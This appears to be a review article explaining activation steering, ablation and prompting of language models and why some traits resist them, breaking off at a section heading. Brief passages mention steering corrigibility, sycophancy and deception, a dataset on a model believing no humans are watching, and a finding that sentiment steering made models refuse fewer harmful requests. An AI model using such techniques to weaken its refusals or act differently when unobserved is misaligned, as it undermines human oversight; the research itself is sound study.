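# Why behavioural interventions on language models work for some traits and fail for others

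## The three interventions and how their success is measured

A behavioural intervention changes how a trained language model behaves without retraining it. Researchers use three main kinds. Prompting adds an instruction to the model's input. Steering adds a vector to the model's internal state while it generates a reply, and ablation removes part of that state. Researchers have used these interventions to make chatbots less sycophantic, give them personalities and study how they work internally.

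A trait is a behaviour that someone wants to raise or lower, and none of the three interventions works equally well on every trait. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) applied one steering recipe to 50 traits in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and had another model score the results from 0 to 100. Steering averaged 90.8 on personality traits such as neuroticism, slightly above the 87.9 for prompting, which means telling the model to take on the trait. On public figures such as Marie Curie, steering averaged 51.4 and prompting 89.1. The traits themselves may explain this difference, but it could also come from Llama 3.1 8B or from how Bas and Novak built their vectors and scored the text. Telling these explanations apart takes some detail on what each intervention does.

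### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers for each token, called its activation. The Llama-type model examined in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers.

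A layer does not replace the vector that it receives. It computes an update and adds it:

h(after) = h(before) + attention update + feed-forward update

The attention update draws on earlier tokens, and the feed-forward update works on each token separately. The model adds both updates to a running vector, and *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) traces the vector's name, the "residual stream", to this addition. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1 (*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, 2026).

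Each layer adds its output to the stream, so a vector inserted halfway through the model stays in the stream and becomes part of every later layer's input. This changes the final vector, which the model uses to compute its probabilities, and so changes the text.

The hard part is choosing which way to move the activation. Steering and ablation both rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent many traits as directions in activation space, so that an activation further along the direction goes with more of the trait. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi et al., 2025) finds much stronger support for the view that some features are linear than for the view that all are. A single vector is unsuitable for a trait that has no such direction.

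### Steering

The usual way to find a direction is to compare activations on examples with the trait and examples without it. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, start from multiple-choice questions. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang; "yes" shows corrigibility, a willingness to accept changes to itself. They make two copies of the question, append the letter of the corrigible answer to one and the other letter to its twin, and record the activation at that letter in both. Then they subtract and average over many questions:

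v = average of (activation with the trait − activation without it)

The two copies are paired so that everything they share cancels. The corrigible answer has to be "A" about as often as "B", or the vector will partly encode the letter.

Other researchers don't use answer letters. Bas and Novak wrote five prompts that elicit each trait and five that elicit its opposite or neutral behaviour, and combined each with 20 questions. Some researchers use two unrelated sets of text, one with the trait and one without. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of more than 130 papers, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) prefer matched pairs, because unmatched sets can differ in topic, length or tone as well as in the trait. The subtraction returns the average of all these differences, including those the researcher didn't intend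 to capture.

To steer, one multiplies the vector by a number α, the steering strength, and adds the result to the activation at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

A negative α pushes the model away from the trait. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every token after the user's prompt. Some other groups add it at every position, and others only at the last one.

Suppose that activations are two-dimensional and that one pair of examples has activations (4, 7) with the trait and (3, 1) without it, while a second pair has (6, 5) with it and (1, 3) without it. The differences are (1, 6) and (5, 2), and their average is v = (3, 4). If a new token has activation h = (2, 1), adding v once gives (5, 5), which is close to (5, 6), the average of the examples with the trait. Adding v four times gives (14, 17), which is far from all four examples.

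### Ablation

Ablation needs the same direction at length 1. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so the unit direction is u = (0.6, 0.8). The component of h along u is the dot product, 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Ablation subtracts exactly that much of u:

h′ = h − (h·u)u

which gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The component along u is now zero, and the part of h at right angles to u has not changed.

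| Operation on h = (2, 1) | Result | Component along u |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 |
| Steer, α = 1 | (5, 5) | 7 |
| Steer, α = 4 | (14, 17) | 22 |
| Steer, α = −1 | (−1, −3) | −3 |
| Ablate | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |

Ablation differs from negative steering because it shifts each token by however much of the direction that token contains, rather than by a fixed amount. A token at (1, −2), whose component is −1, therefore moves towards the trait. Ablation has no strength to choose, and the sign of the direction doesn't matter because, as *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) points out, projecting out u and projecting out −u remove the same thing. Ablation also sets the component to zero, which is not necessarily the level at which the trait is absent. In the example above, the two activations without the trait average 2.8 along u.

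*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) tests both operations on one trait in Llama 3.3 70B, the tendency to ask a clarifying question instead of answering. The unsteered model did this on 40% of 50 test prompts. Steering moved the rate to 0% at one extreme and 86% at the other. Ablation cut the number of such replies from 21 to 9 of 50, and from 23 to 5 when the training and test halves were swapped. It was applied at all 80 layers because later layers can otherwise write the direction back in. Since any edit might disturb a model enough to change its behaviour, the paper also tests the removal of a random direction. This altered the wording of most replies but barely changed the number of clarifying questions, which was 19 in the first test and 23 in the second.

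Steering shows that a push along the direction is enough to produce the behaviour, while ablation shows how much the behaviour depends on the direction when the model isn't being steered. Researchers also ablate other things, such as a single learned feature or a whole component of the network.

### Prompting

Prompting works by describing the trait in the input. Bas and Novak used a plain template, "You are" followed by a description and then the question. The instruction still acts through the residual stream, since later tokens can draw on it through attention, but the model's computation determines what changes, and the researcher doesn't specify a direction.

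A steering method can look good when compared with a poor prompt. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, therefore test both a fixed instruction with the trait filled in and a short context that another language model writes for each trait. They also note that prompting gives no numerical control over the strength of a trait. One can write "be very neurotic", but no change in wording corresponds to raising α by a tenth.

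### Scoring the result

The simplest scores come from multiple-choice questions in which one option shows the trait. Panickssery and colleagues averaged the probability that the model gave to that option over 50 questions not used to build the vector. In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the corrigibility vector raised the score from 0.57 to 0.83. Prompting the model to be corrigible raised it to 0.79, and combining the two raised it to 0.93. The sycophancy vector was meant to raise the sycophancy score but lowered it slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) still uses this measure.

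Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, work with logits instead:

m = logit of the option with the trait − logit of the other option

The choice of scale affects how steerable a trait appears. With two options, m = 0 means a probability of 50%, m = 2 means 88%, m = 4 means 98% and m = 6 means 99.8%. A push of two logits therefore raises the probability by 38 percentage points for a trait that starts at m = 0, but by less than two points for a trait that starts at m = 4, which the model already displayed nearly all the time. The second trait seems to resist steering on the probability scale, even though both respond equally in logits.

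*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) defines the effect on a single question as m with steering minus m without it. Tan and colleagues average m over a whole dataset at each of seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, then fit a straight line to the averages. They call the slope steerability, and a negative slope means that the vector lowers the trait it was meant to raise. The average can hide differences between questions. In several of their datasets, the vector had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half of the questions.

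A slope over answer letters cannot show whether the model still writes sensible prose. Steerability in the broader sense covers this too, since it means how far an intervention can move a trait while the text stays coherent and on topic. Most recent work therefore scores free text, usually with a judge model, a language model that grades the replies. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the trait from 1 to 10. Bas and Novak made separate calls to GPT-4.1 to score the trait, coherence (whether the text makes sense as a whole) and relevance (whether it addresses the question), each from 0 to 100. The extra calls are worthwhile because a reply made up of anxious fragments may score high for neuroticism and still be useless as an answer.

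Some benchmarks fold the marks into one. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, have a judge give 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the trait (C), for relation to the instruction (I) and for fluency (F), and take the harmonic mean:

overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

with an overall score of 0 if any of the marks is 0. Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. Marks of 2, 2 and 0 give 0, where an ordinary average would give 1.33, so a method cannot buy its score with trait expression alone. Wu and colleagues choose the steering strength on half of the instructions and report the score on the other half, which stops a lucky setting from flattering a method. Yang and colleagues use the same overall score but also run tests of knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks, since a steered model can write a fluent, relevant reply and still have lost abilities that the reply did not call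 on.

Counting replies is enough to measure a trait that either occurs or does not, such as Jalal-Kamali's clarifying questions. But there is no fixed way to convert between a count, a probability, a logit difference and a judge's score out of 100.

### Strength and the inverted U

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) sorts steered replies into three outcomes. In an under-steered reply, the trait does not appear. In a successful one, the trait appears and the reply answers the prompt coherently. An over-steered reply no longer answers the prompt coherently. In the paper's example, a model is asked what machine learning is while a vector pushes it towards emojis. An under-steered reply is an ordinary definition, a successful one is a definition with an emoji or two, and an over-steered one is a long row of emojis.

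They generated 1.4 million replies for 150 traits in three small models and labelled them with a judge model whose labels agreed well with those of human annotators. As strength rose, under-steering became steadily rarer and over-steering steadily more common. The share of successes rose to a peak and then fell, forming the inverted-U curve. Bas and Novak found the same shape in the trait score itself, while coherence and relevance declined throughout. Many traits therefore weaken past some strength, and the penalty for bad prose only partly explains the curve.

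Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, offer an explanation from a simplified model in which a matrix W turns activations directly into logits. Steering changes the logits to

W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv

so that each token's logit rises or falls at its own constant rate as α grows. Softmax makes the tokens compete for a total probability of 1. A typical word related to the trait gains for a while and then loses ground to whichever word has the fastest-growing logit. Words unrelated to the trait peak earlier, and this leaves a range of strengths at which trait words have the advantage but the model still has many of them to choose from. Beyond that range nearly all the probability lands on a few tokens, which looks a lot like the row of emojis. The proof assumes that every concept owns a separate set of words, which the authors concede is unrealistic,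 though experiments on eleven language models bore out the predictions.

The location of the peak varies widely. In Fan and colleagues' data, some traits pass from under-steering to over-steering with a small change in strength, while others have a wide safe range. Strengths also do not carry over between methods. In two of their three models, a vector from a trained classifier needed roughly 20 times the strength of a mean-difference vector for a comparable effect. Using one fixed α for all traits would therefore be a poor test, because a trait could fail only because its peak is at a different α.

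Not every published curve peaks within the range of strengths tested. In Jalal-Kamali's experiment, the model asked clarifying questions more often with each increase in strength, and its text stayed fluent throughout. The strongest push was about as long as a typical activation at that layer. This trait may have an unusually wide range, or the peak may lie beyond the strengths he tried.

### Moderators

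A moderator is a property of the trait, the model or the study that is associated with a larger or smaller effect. If steering works better on traits that need no stored facts, then dependence on facts is a moderator. A moderator may not be the cause of the difference in effect. For example, public figures differ from personality traits in how much they rely on biography, but also in how narrow they are and in what a judge looks for, and any of these could explain why an intervention works better on one than the other.

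Bas and Novak kept the model and method fixed, so the gap between their 90.8 and 51.4 comes from the trait. Measuring variation that comes from the model requires testing one trait across many models. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction behind giving in, which means dropping a correct answer when the user objects. Ablating it in Qwen2.5-7B cut such reversals by 4.8 percentage points, about a quarter of them. The same procedure had no detectable effect in Llama 3.1 8B, where the 95% interval ran from a fall of 2.0 points to a rise of 4.8, so an effect as large as Qwen's looks unlikely. They also report no effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but that interval ran from a fall of 5.9 points to a rise of 2.1, which includes a fall as large as the 7B model's. In both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, the direction separated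 giving in from holding firm less cleanly, so the results may differ because of the quality of the direction found in each model.

Researchers decide which layer to steer, how many examples to use, how to pick the strength, and how to score the results. For example, Bas and Novak steered only at layer 15, while Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer first. Such choices can raise or lower a trait's score without any difference in the trait.

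Published results tend to mix the effects of the trait, the model and the scoring method. Tan and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with Qwen 1.5 14B and concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset, since similar datasets were steerable in both. That counts against the model as the main source of variation. But each of their datasets pairs a trait with one set of questions, and a badly written set would look just like a trait that is hard to steer. Comparing results across papers makes the problem worse. If one group tests sycophancy in Llama with answer probabilities and another tests pirate talk in Gemma with a judge, the gap between their results could come from the trait, the model or the scoring, and averaging the results can't separate them.

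## Theoretical reasons why traits should differ

Theory can help separate these causes because we can use it to predict which property of a trait should matter. If the traits predicted to be difficult are difficult across several models and scoring methods, the trait itself is the most likely cause. The literature contains six such explanations: linearity, output alignment, interference, strength, availability and redundancy.

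### Linearity

Braun points out in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that one vector can work on every prompt only if the trait has a direction, that direction stays the same across contexts, and moving further along it strengthens the trait. He considers it almost certain that some features of a transformer don't meet such conditions.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims about different objects, since a vector's length matters for steering but not for ablation. Their example is a well-known study of refusal by Arditi and colleagues, who added a vector at its full length and separately projected out its direction. Arditi and colleagues took both successes as evidence for a single refusal direction, although success with one method does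 not guarantee success with the other.

A property can also be linear and still need two dimensions. For example, models represent the days of the week on a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced, the step from Monday to Tuesday points in almost the opposite direction to the step from Thursday to Friday, so no single vector can move every day to the next.

A similar problem arises when a trait's direction changes with context. Suppose that sycophancy corresponds to (1, 0) when a user asks for comments on a poem and to (0, 1) when a user disputes a fact. A contrast set with equal numbers of both gives the average v = (0.5, 0.5). In either context, adding v moves the activation half as far as intended along the sycophancy direction, and equally far along a direction unrelated to sycophancy in that context. Doubling the strength corrects the first shift but also doubles the unrelated one.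 If the two directions were 120 degrees apart instead of 90, adding v would produce only a quarter of the intended shift, and at 180 degrees it would produce none. Ablation would also be incomplete, because removing the component along v from the activation (1, 0) leaves (0.5, −0.5), which retains half of the sycophancy.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of change in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They trained a linear classifier to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions, then measured answers along the same direction during conversations. When the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the conversation included a few reversed answers, the classifier labelled factual answers as non-factual. The researchers then added reversed examples to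 the training data to make the direction more robust. In a replayed conversation about machine consciousness, the labels still flipped for answers about whether the model has subjective experiences, but mostly stayed the same for answers to basic science questions.

If answers switch sides along a direction, that does not prove that the direction's meaning changed. The direction might represent whatever the model's current role would assert, in which case only the answers' positions along it changed. The steering experiments in the same paper bear more directly on the argument. Pushing along one direction had opposite effects at different points in some conversations but not in others, though the team tested only a few conversations.

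If linearity matters, traits that take the same form everywhere, such as writing in capitals, should respond better to a single vector than traits whose form depends on the situation. Measurements of how closely the directions of a trait's example pairs agree test this argument. It would be weakened if steering with one vector per trait, with the strength tuned for each, worked as well for a trait whose pairs point in widely different directions as for a trait whose pairs agree.

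### Output alignment

A direction can be the same in every context and still fail, because the model has to turn it into the right words. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, starts from the readout C, which consists of the model's final normalisation step and the matrix that converts activations into logits. If C is roughly linear, then adding a vector d gives

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

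C(h) is what the model would have produced anyway, so C(d) is the whole effect of steering. It has one number for each token in the vocabulary. In a vocabulary of two words, "joy" and "table", with logits of 1 and 2, "joy" has a probability of 27%. If C(d) is (3, 0), the logits become 4 and 2 and the probability of "joy" rises to 88%. If C(d) is (3, 3), both logits rise equally and the probabilities stay the same, however long the vector is.

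Billa derives three cases from this. If the model has not yet computed the concept at a given layer, no steering method can work there. If the concept is present in a form that the readout does not pick up, a mean-difference vector fails, though a nonlinear method might succeed. If the concept lines up with the readout, the mean-difference vector works. A trait with its own vocabulary, such as joy, should therefore be easier to steer than one whose words depend on the question. Sycophancy may require "yes" with one user and "no" with the next, and no fixed C(d) favours both.

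Billa reports two exceptions. For parity, whether a number is odd or even, the logit lens (the readout applied at an intermediate layer) gave the right answer fairly often, but steering had almost no effect. C(d) ranked the token "odd" only 13,440th, so this failure fits the argument. For gender, C(d) correctly favoured "she", yet the probability of "she" barely rose. Billa's explanation is that the probability was already about 40%, which left little room for an increase. But it could still have risen by 60 percentage points, so this looks more like a real counterexample.

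The approximation fails when the added vector is large. Normalisation rescales every activation to a standard size, so if the added vector is long enough, the original activation has almost no effect on the result. With h = (2, 1) and v = (3, 4) from the earlier example, a strength of 100 gives (302, 401). Scaled to length 1, this is (0.60, 0.80), which matches the direction of v to two decimal places. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as strength grows in a transformer, the logits approach those of the normalised steering vector alone, so the output stops depending on the prompt.

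It can also fail when the vector is added well before the last layer, since C(d) leaves out how the remaining layers respond. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that natural activations lie in separate basins and that later layers push a disturbed activation back into one. A small vector would then have almost no effect, while a larger one would move the activation into a different basin, so the response would look like a step rather than a straight line.

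McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) report in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* that Llama 3.3 70B, when steered off topic, sometimes broke off with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the topic while the vector was still active. Simple addition does not predict this recovery either. The recovery occurred at a rate of only 3.8%, so it can't explain most failures.

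The argument also covers only one token at a time, and Billa's main tests use single-token answers, whereas sycophancy or neuroticism develops over many tokens. A vector would refute the argument if it reliably produced a trait even though C(d) gave the trait's tokens no advantage. If such vectors worked only when added in early layers, the argument could still hold for vectors added near the output.

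### Interference

A model has far more traits, facts and topics to represent than it has dimensions. The usual explanation for how it represents them all is superposition, in which many features share the same dimensions by using overlapping directions. Steering along one feature's direction may therefore change other features too. Such side effects would conflict with the ideal form of the linear representation hypothesis. The formal definition in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), which follows earlier work by Park and colleagues, requires that moving along one attribute's direction leave the probabilities of unrelated attributes unchanged, a condition called causal selectivity.

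Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that the number of features a model can store can grow exponentially with its number of dimensions, provided that only a few, k, are active at once. The number of dimensions required grows roughly with k² if a linear probe has to read each feature, and roughly with k if the decoding can be nonlinear. Interference should therefore be worse in texts that activate many features at once.

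Overlap between two directions does not always cause interference, however. Garg and colleagues distinguish the vector that writes a feature into the activation from the probe that reads it out, and only overlap between one feature's writing vector and another feature's probe causes interference. For example, if "cat" has writing vector (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.6, 0.8), the two vectors overlap considerably. But the probes (1, −0.75) for "cat" and (0, 1.25) for "happy" read each feature perfectly, and adding the "cat" vector does not change the "happy" reading.

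*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that even when a concept is linear, a steering vector estimated from limited examples may also capture factors that occur alongside it. If the cat texts are also happier than the others, the vector might be "cat" plus half of "happy", and steering with it will make the model more cheerful. Ablation can go wrong even with the right vector. Removing the "cat" direction from a purely happy text changes its "cat" reading from 0 to −0.6.

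*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases its theory on overlap between concepts. The three concepts in its counterexample to perfectly independent control are flipping the sign of a point's X, Y or Z coordinate. Each flip can happen without the others, but a two-dimensional model has room for at most two directions at right angles, so changing one of the three concepts must disturb another. The same is true whenever independent concepts outnumber dimensions.

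Under this hypothesis, concepts are still linear directions, but they no longer have to be at right angles to each other. For a single prompt, D is the difference between the activation behind a fluent reply with the trait and the activation behind the ordinary reply. D is the sum of contributions from many concepts, including the trait itself, and the line along D is the axis of a cylinder. Each contribution has one part along the axis and another at right angles to it. The parts at right angles must cancel because D lies along the axis.

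A steering vector averaged over many prompts rarely lies exactly along the axis of any one of them. Most of its off-axis component lies in what Gao and colleagues call the normal plane, a two-dimensional summary of the directions perpendicular to the axis. Depending on the sector of the plane it falls in, this component reinforces either the trait or competing concepts that delay or suppress it. D and the steering vector determine the component's size but not which kind of sector it falls in, because different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same D. For example, in two dimensions, (1, 1) could be one unit each of the concepts (1, 0) and (0, 1), or 1.41 units of a third concept that points along the diagonal.

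The theory therefore predicts steady averages over many prompts and unpredictable results on single ones. Gao and colleagues tested it on 100 concepts. In Gemma 2B, when they shrank the part of the vector that lies off the axis, the trait appeared only at higher strengths and the text stayed valid for longer, as predicted. They also found that prompts with similar values of D did not need similar strengths (correlation −0.03). This fits the theory, but noise in measuring the strength at which a trait first appears would produce the same result.

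The counterexample proves only that some overlap is unavoidable, and that overlap may be small. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, where 0 means a right angle and 1 the same direction. Overlaps this small matter only when many add up. Serious interference is more likely between traits that often appear together in ordinary text. For example, toxic text is usually negative in sentiment, and Braun cites a finding that steering towards positive sentiment made models refuse fewer harmful requests. Traits that appear together like this should be harder to control without side effects. If they proved as easy to isolate as other traits, interference would explain little of why interventions work better for some traits than for others.

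### Strength

Traits may also differ in how hard one has to push, and in what the push costs. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the constant rate at which steering changes the logit of a token z is

M(z) = average log-probability of z after texts with the trait − average log-probability of z after texts without it

Suppose that "sad" has a probability of 4% after sad texts and 1% after others, while "sob" has a probability of 1% after sad texts and 0.1% after others. Each unit of strength multiplies the odds of "sad" by 4 and those of "sob" by 10, relative to a neutral word. On an ordinary prompt, "sad" is ten times as likely as "sob". At a strength of 1 it is four times as likely, at 2 it is 1.6 times as likely, and at 3 "sob" is more likely. As strength increases, the probability of "sad" rises and then falls, even though the word fits the trait.

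In this theory, the combined probability of all the trait's words never falls as strength increases, but follows an S-shaped curve and levels off. Yet Bas and Novak found that trait scores fall at high strength. One possible reason is that a judge scores whole replies and may not count the same word repeated forty times as an expression of sadness. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also saw cases in which punctuation marks became dominant. *Why Steering Works* (2026) offers a different account, in which the log-odds of the preferred answer rise almost linearly at first, then decay because the activation has left the region the model normally uses.

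The theory also puts a price on steering. Cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, rises near zero strength by about

½ × (variance of M) × α²

The formula has no linear term in α, so halving a small steering strength cuts the damage to a quarter but the gain in the trait only by about half. The variance of M differs between traits, and steering a trait that changes the probabilities of common words very unevenly will do more damage at a given strength. A longer vector increases both gain and damage, so a fair comparison would measure the gain at equal damage.

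The push required also depends on how common the trait is to begin with. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat a model's behaviour as a belief about which concept applies. Steering shifts the prior, and examples in the prompt add evidence. The two effects add up in log-odds:

log-odds of the trait = b + aα + γN^k

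Here b is the starting level, a is how strongly the trait responds to the vector, N is the number of examples in the prompt, γ is their weight, and k is below 1 because each new example adds less than the last. If a = 2, a trait with b = −1 starts at 27% and reaches 50% at a strength of 0.5, while a trait with b = −6 starts at 0.2% and needs a strength of 3 to reach 50%. If the text becomes incoherent at strengths beyond 2, steering alone can raise the second trait only to 12%, and any further increase has to come from examples in the prompt.

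The formula predicted held-out results for five personas in Llama 3.1 8B with an average correlation of 0.98. But Bigelow and colleagues chose datasets on which they expected both steering and examples to work, so the fit does not show why other traits fail. The S-curve held for steering strengths from −3 to 3 for traits such as narcissism, but only from −1.5 to 1.5 for traits such as moral nihilism.

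If strength is the main cause, tuning α separately for each trait should remove much of the difference between traits.

### Availability

A vector can strengthen a computation that the model already performs, but it may not be able to supply knowledge that the model lacks. In the Bayesian account of Bigelow and colleagues, steering shifts the model's belief in a concept, so it can't work if the model doesn't represent that concept at all. They suggest this may be why steering had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini, though the cause could also be a nonlinear representation or a poor vector.

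Prompting also has limits. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a trained model as a Bayesian predictor over the tasks in its training data. A prompt conditions this predictor, but for some target tasks no prompt is enough and the weights have to change. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs a tiny dataset and proves that no tuned prompt can make a given single-layer transformer reproduce it. These results concern idealised or very small models. In practice, a prompt has one clear advantage over a vector, because its author can include facts the model lacks.

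Steering did very poorly on public figures in Bas and Novak's experiment, more likely because of a failure of output alignment than of availability. Each question put to a model playing Marie Curie calls for a different fact and therefore different words, and one fixed vector cannot favour them all at once. The role does require her biography, but a short prompt worked well on the same figures, so the necessary knowledge was evidently available in the model. Missing knowledge should make both steering and short prompts fail. The clearest evidence against the availability argument would be a vector that made a model state correct facts that no prompt could elicit.

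### Redundancy

If several pathways in a model can each produce a trait, the trait should be easy to induce by steering but hard to remove by ablation. Suppose a trait appears whenever pathway A or pathway B is active. Steering can induce it by activating either one. Ablating only A or only B leaves the trait in place, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters, even though ablating both would remove the trait.

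Some parts of a model compensate for damage to other parts only after it occurs. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated one attention layer and found that another layer made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have been expected to teach such robustness. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extends the finding to individual attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, and describes the repair as widespread but imperfect and noisy. Both papers measure effects on the next token, so they make redundancy plausible for traits such as sycophancy but don't demonstrate it.

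The method of ablation also matters. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) points out that setting a component to zero and setting it to its average value are different doses. A trait may survive a small dose without being redundant. Separate pathways also don't protect a trait if they all write along the same direction, because ablating that direction at every layer, as Jalal-Kamali did, removes all their contributions together. Redundancy should protect a trait only when its pathways use different directions or when the ablation targets a single component. It would not explain why a trait survived both the removal of each pathway separately and the removal of all of them together.

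### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these explanations can apply to one trait, and most of them predict a weak response to steering. Only availability also limits prompting, so if a trait responds to a short prompt but not to a vector, the cause is probably linearity, output alignment, interference or strength. Tuning α checks for strength. Building a separate vector for each context checks for linearity, because steering should then work if the trait's direction differs between contexts. Comparing C(d) with the trait's vocabulary checks for output alignment, and scoring other traits checks for interference by showing whether the vector changes them too.

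| Explanation | Intervention concerned | Traits that should be hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | Steering, ablation | Those whose direction changes with context |
| Output alignment | Steering | Those whose words depend on the question |
| Interference | Steering, ablation | Those with close relatives among other traits |
| Strength | Steering | Those that start out rare or have a narrow usable range |
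| Availability | Steering, prompting | Those that need knowledge the model lacks |
| Redundancy | Ablation | Those with several separate pathways |

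## Experiments that steer many traits in the same way

These theories' predictions are easiest to test when researchers steer many traits with one method in one model. Then only the trait and what comes with it vary: its example texts, its scoring rubric, and how often the model shows it without steering.

### The same traits respond in different models

Tan and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2024. They took 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions on religious and political views, personality, interests, and safety concerns such as power-seeking. A language model had written most of the datasets. They built one vector per dataset and added each at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B and layer 21 of Qwen 1.5 14B.

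The datasets' steerability rankings in the two models had a correlation of 0.77, so a dataset's rank in one model accounts for about 59% of the variation in its rank in the other. Agreement was also high between every pair of models when Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B were added, even though the Llama model is about 35 times the size of the Gemma model. Repeating the search for the best layer on the datasets that had responded worst gave the same layer for almost all of them, so a badly chosen layer is unlikely to explain these failures.

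The effects of steering on individual questions tended to form one cluster in datasets where steering worked well, but often formed two where it worked badly, such as in a dataset about preferring immediate rewards. In some cases, the vector pushed one of the two clusters the wrong way. This pattern could arise because the trait's direction changes with context or because of a quirk of the answer format.

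Tan and colleagues found evidence of such quirks. Although they had balanced the answer letters and the words "Yes" and "No", the vector for accepting a neutral change of goal worked better when the matching option was "B", and a vector for self-awareness worked better when it was "A". Balancing doesn't stop the model from moving more readily towards one letter than the other. The letter and the word explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

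They also tested whether a vector still works when the prompt changes. For the belief that no humans are watching, they added a sentence such as "You believe you are being watched by humans" to the user's message or to the system message, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. Steerability under the original prompts correlated with steerability under the changed prompts at 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. On average, the vectors were weaker under the changed prompts, especially in Qwen, and the agreement between the two models fell from 0.77 to 0.59.

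Vectors transferred somewhat worse when the two prompts made the unsteered model behave differently (correlations of −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen). This is a practical problem because people mostly steer a model to make it do something it wouldn't otherwise do. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar limit for the Big Five, the five broad dimensions psychologists use to describe personality. Steering reliably changed forced choices and ratings, but explicit personality descriptions in the prompt consistently overrode the vectors.

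### Dispositions and knowledge

Bas and Novak scored free text instead of answer letters, with 1,000 test prompts for each of their 50 traits. They divided the traits into five categories and ordered these by abstraction: style cues, persona archetypes such as pirates and vegans, personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception, and public figures. Results for style cues were mixed. The average trait scores for the other four, out of 100, were:

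| Category | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Persona archetypes | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The steering scores rise from archetypes to personality traits and then fall, so they don't follow the order of abstraction. Bas and Novak explain the scores by distinguishing dispositions from knowledge. A disposition, such as neuroticism or sycophancy, affects how the model talks about any subject. Playing Marie Curie requires knowing particular facts, such as what she discovered. On their account, a vector can strengthen a disposition, but it can't activate a body of facts that the context hasn't already activated.

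The gap between steering and prompting on public figures probably reflects a real weakness of steering, at least in this model and at this layer. The judge used a separate rubric for each trait, but the rubrics for public figures were not simply harsher, since prompting scored nearly 90 under them.

The case for the wider distinction is weaker. Imitating a pirate requires a certain vocabulary but hardly any facts, so Bas and Novak have to count that vocabulary as knowledge to make archetypes fit the distinction. If "knowledge" includes typical words, it covers too many traits to be of much use in predicting which will fail.

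Their own search over steering strengths from 1 to 20 also gave a different ranking. Archetypes and style cues reached the highest peak scores, while personality traits and misaligned behaviours peaked lower and began to decline at lower strengths. Public figures came last in both rankings. The advantage of personality traits over archetypes may therefore depend on the strength used.

A reply can also score high on a trait and still be a poor answer. Across all trials, steered replies averaged 44.0 for relevance, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models, Llama 3.1 8B and a version of GPT-4. Coherence averaged 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting. Both measures decline as steering strength increases, so a well-chosen strength may do better than these averages. But if the replies behind the personality scores lost anything like this much relevance and coherence, 90.8 overstates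 how steerable those traits are.

### Traits that the model already shows

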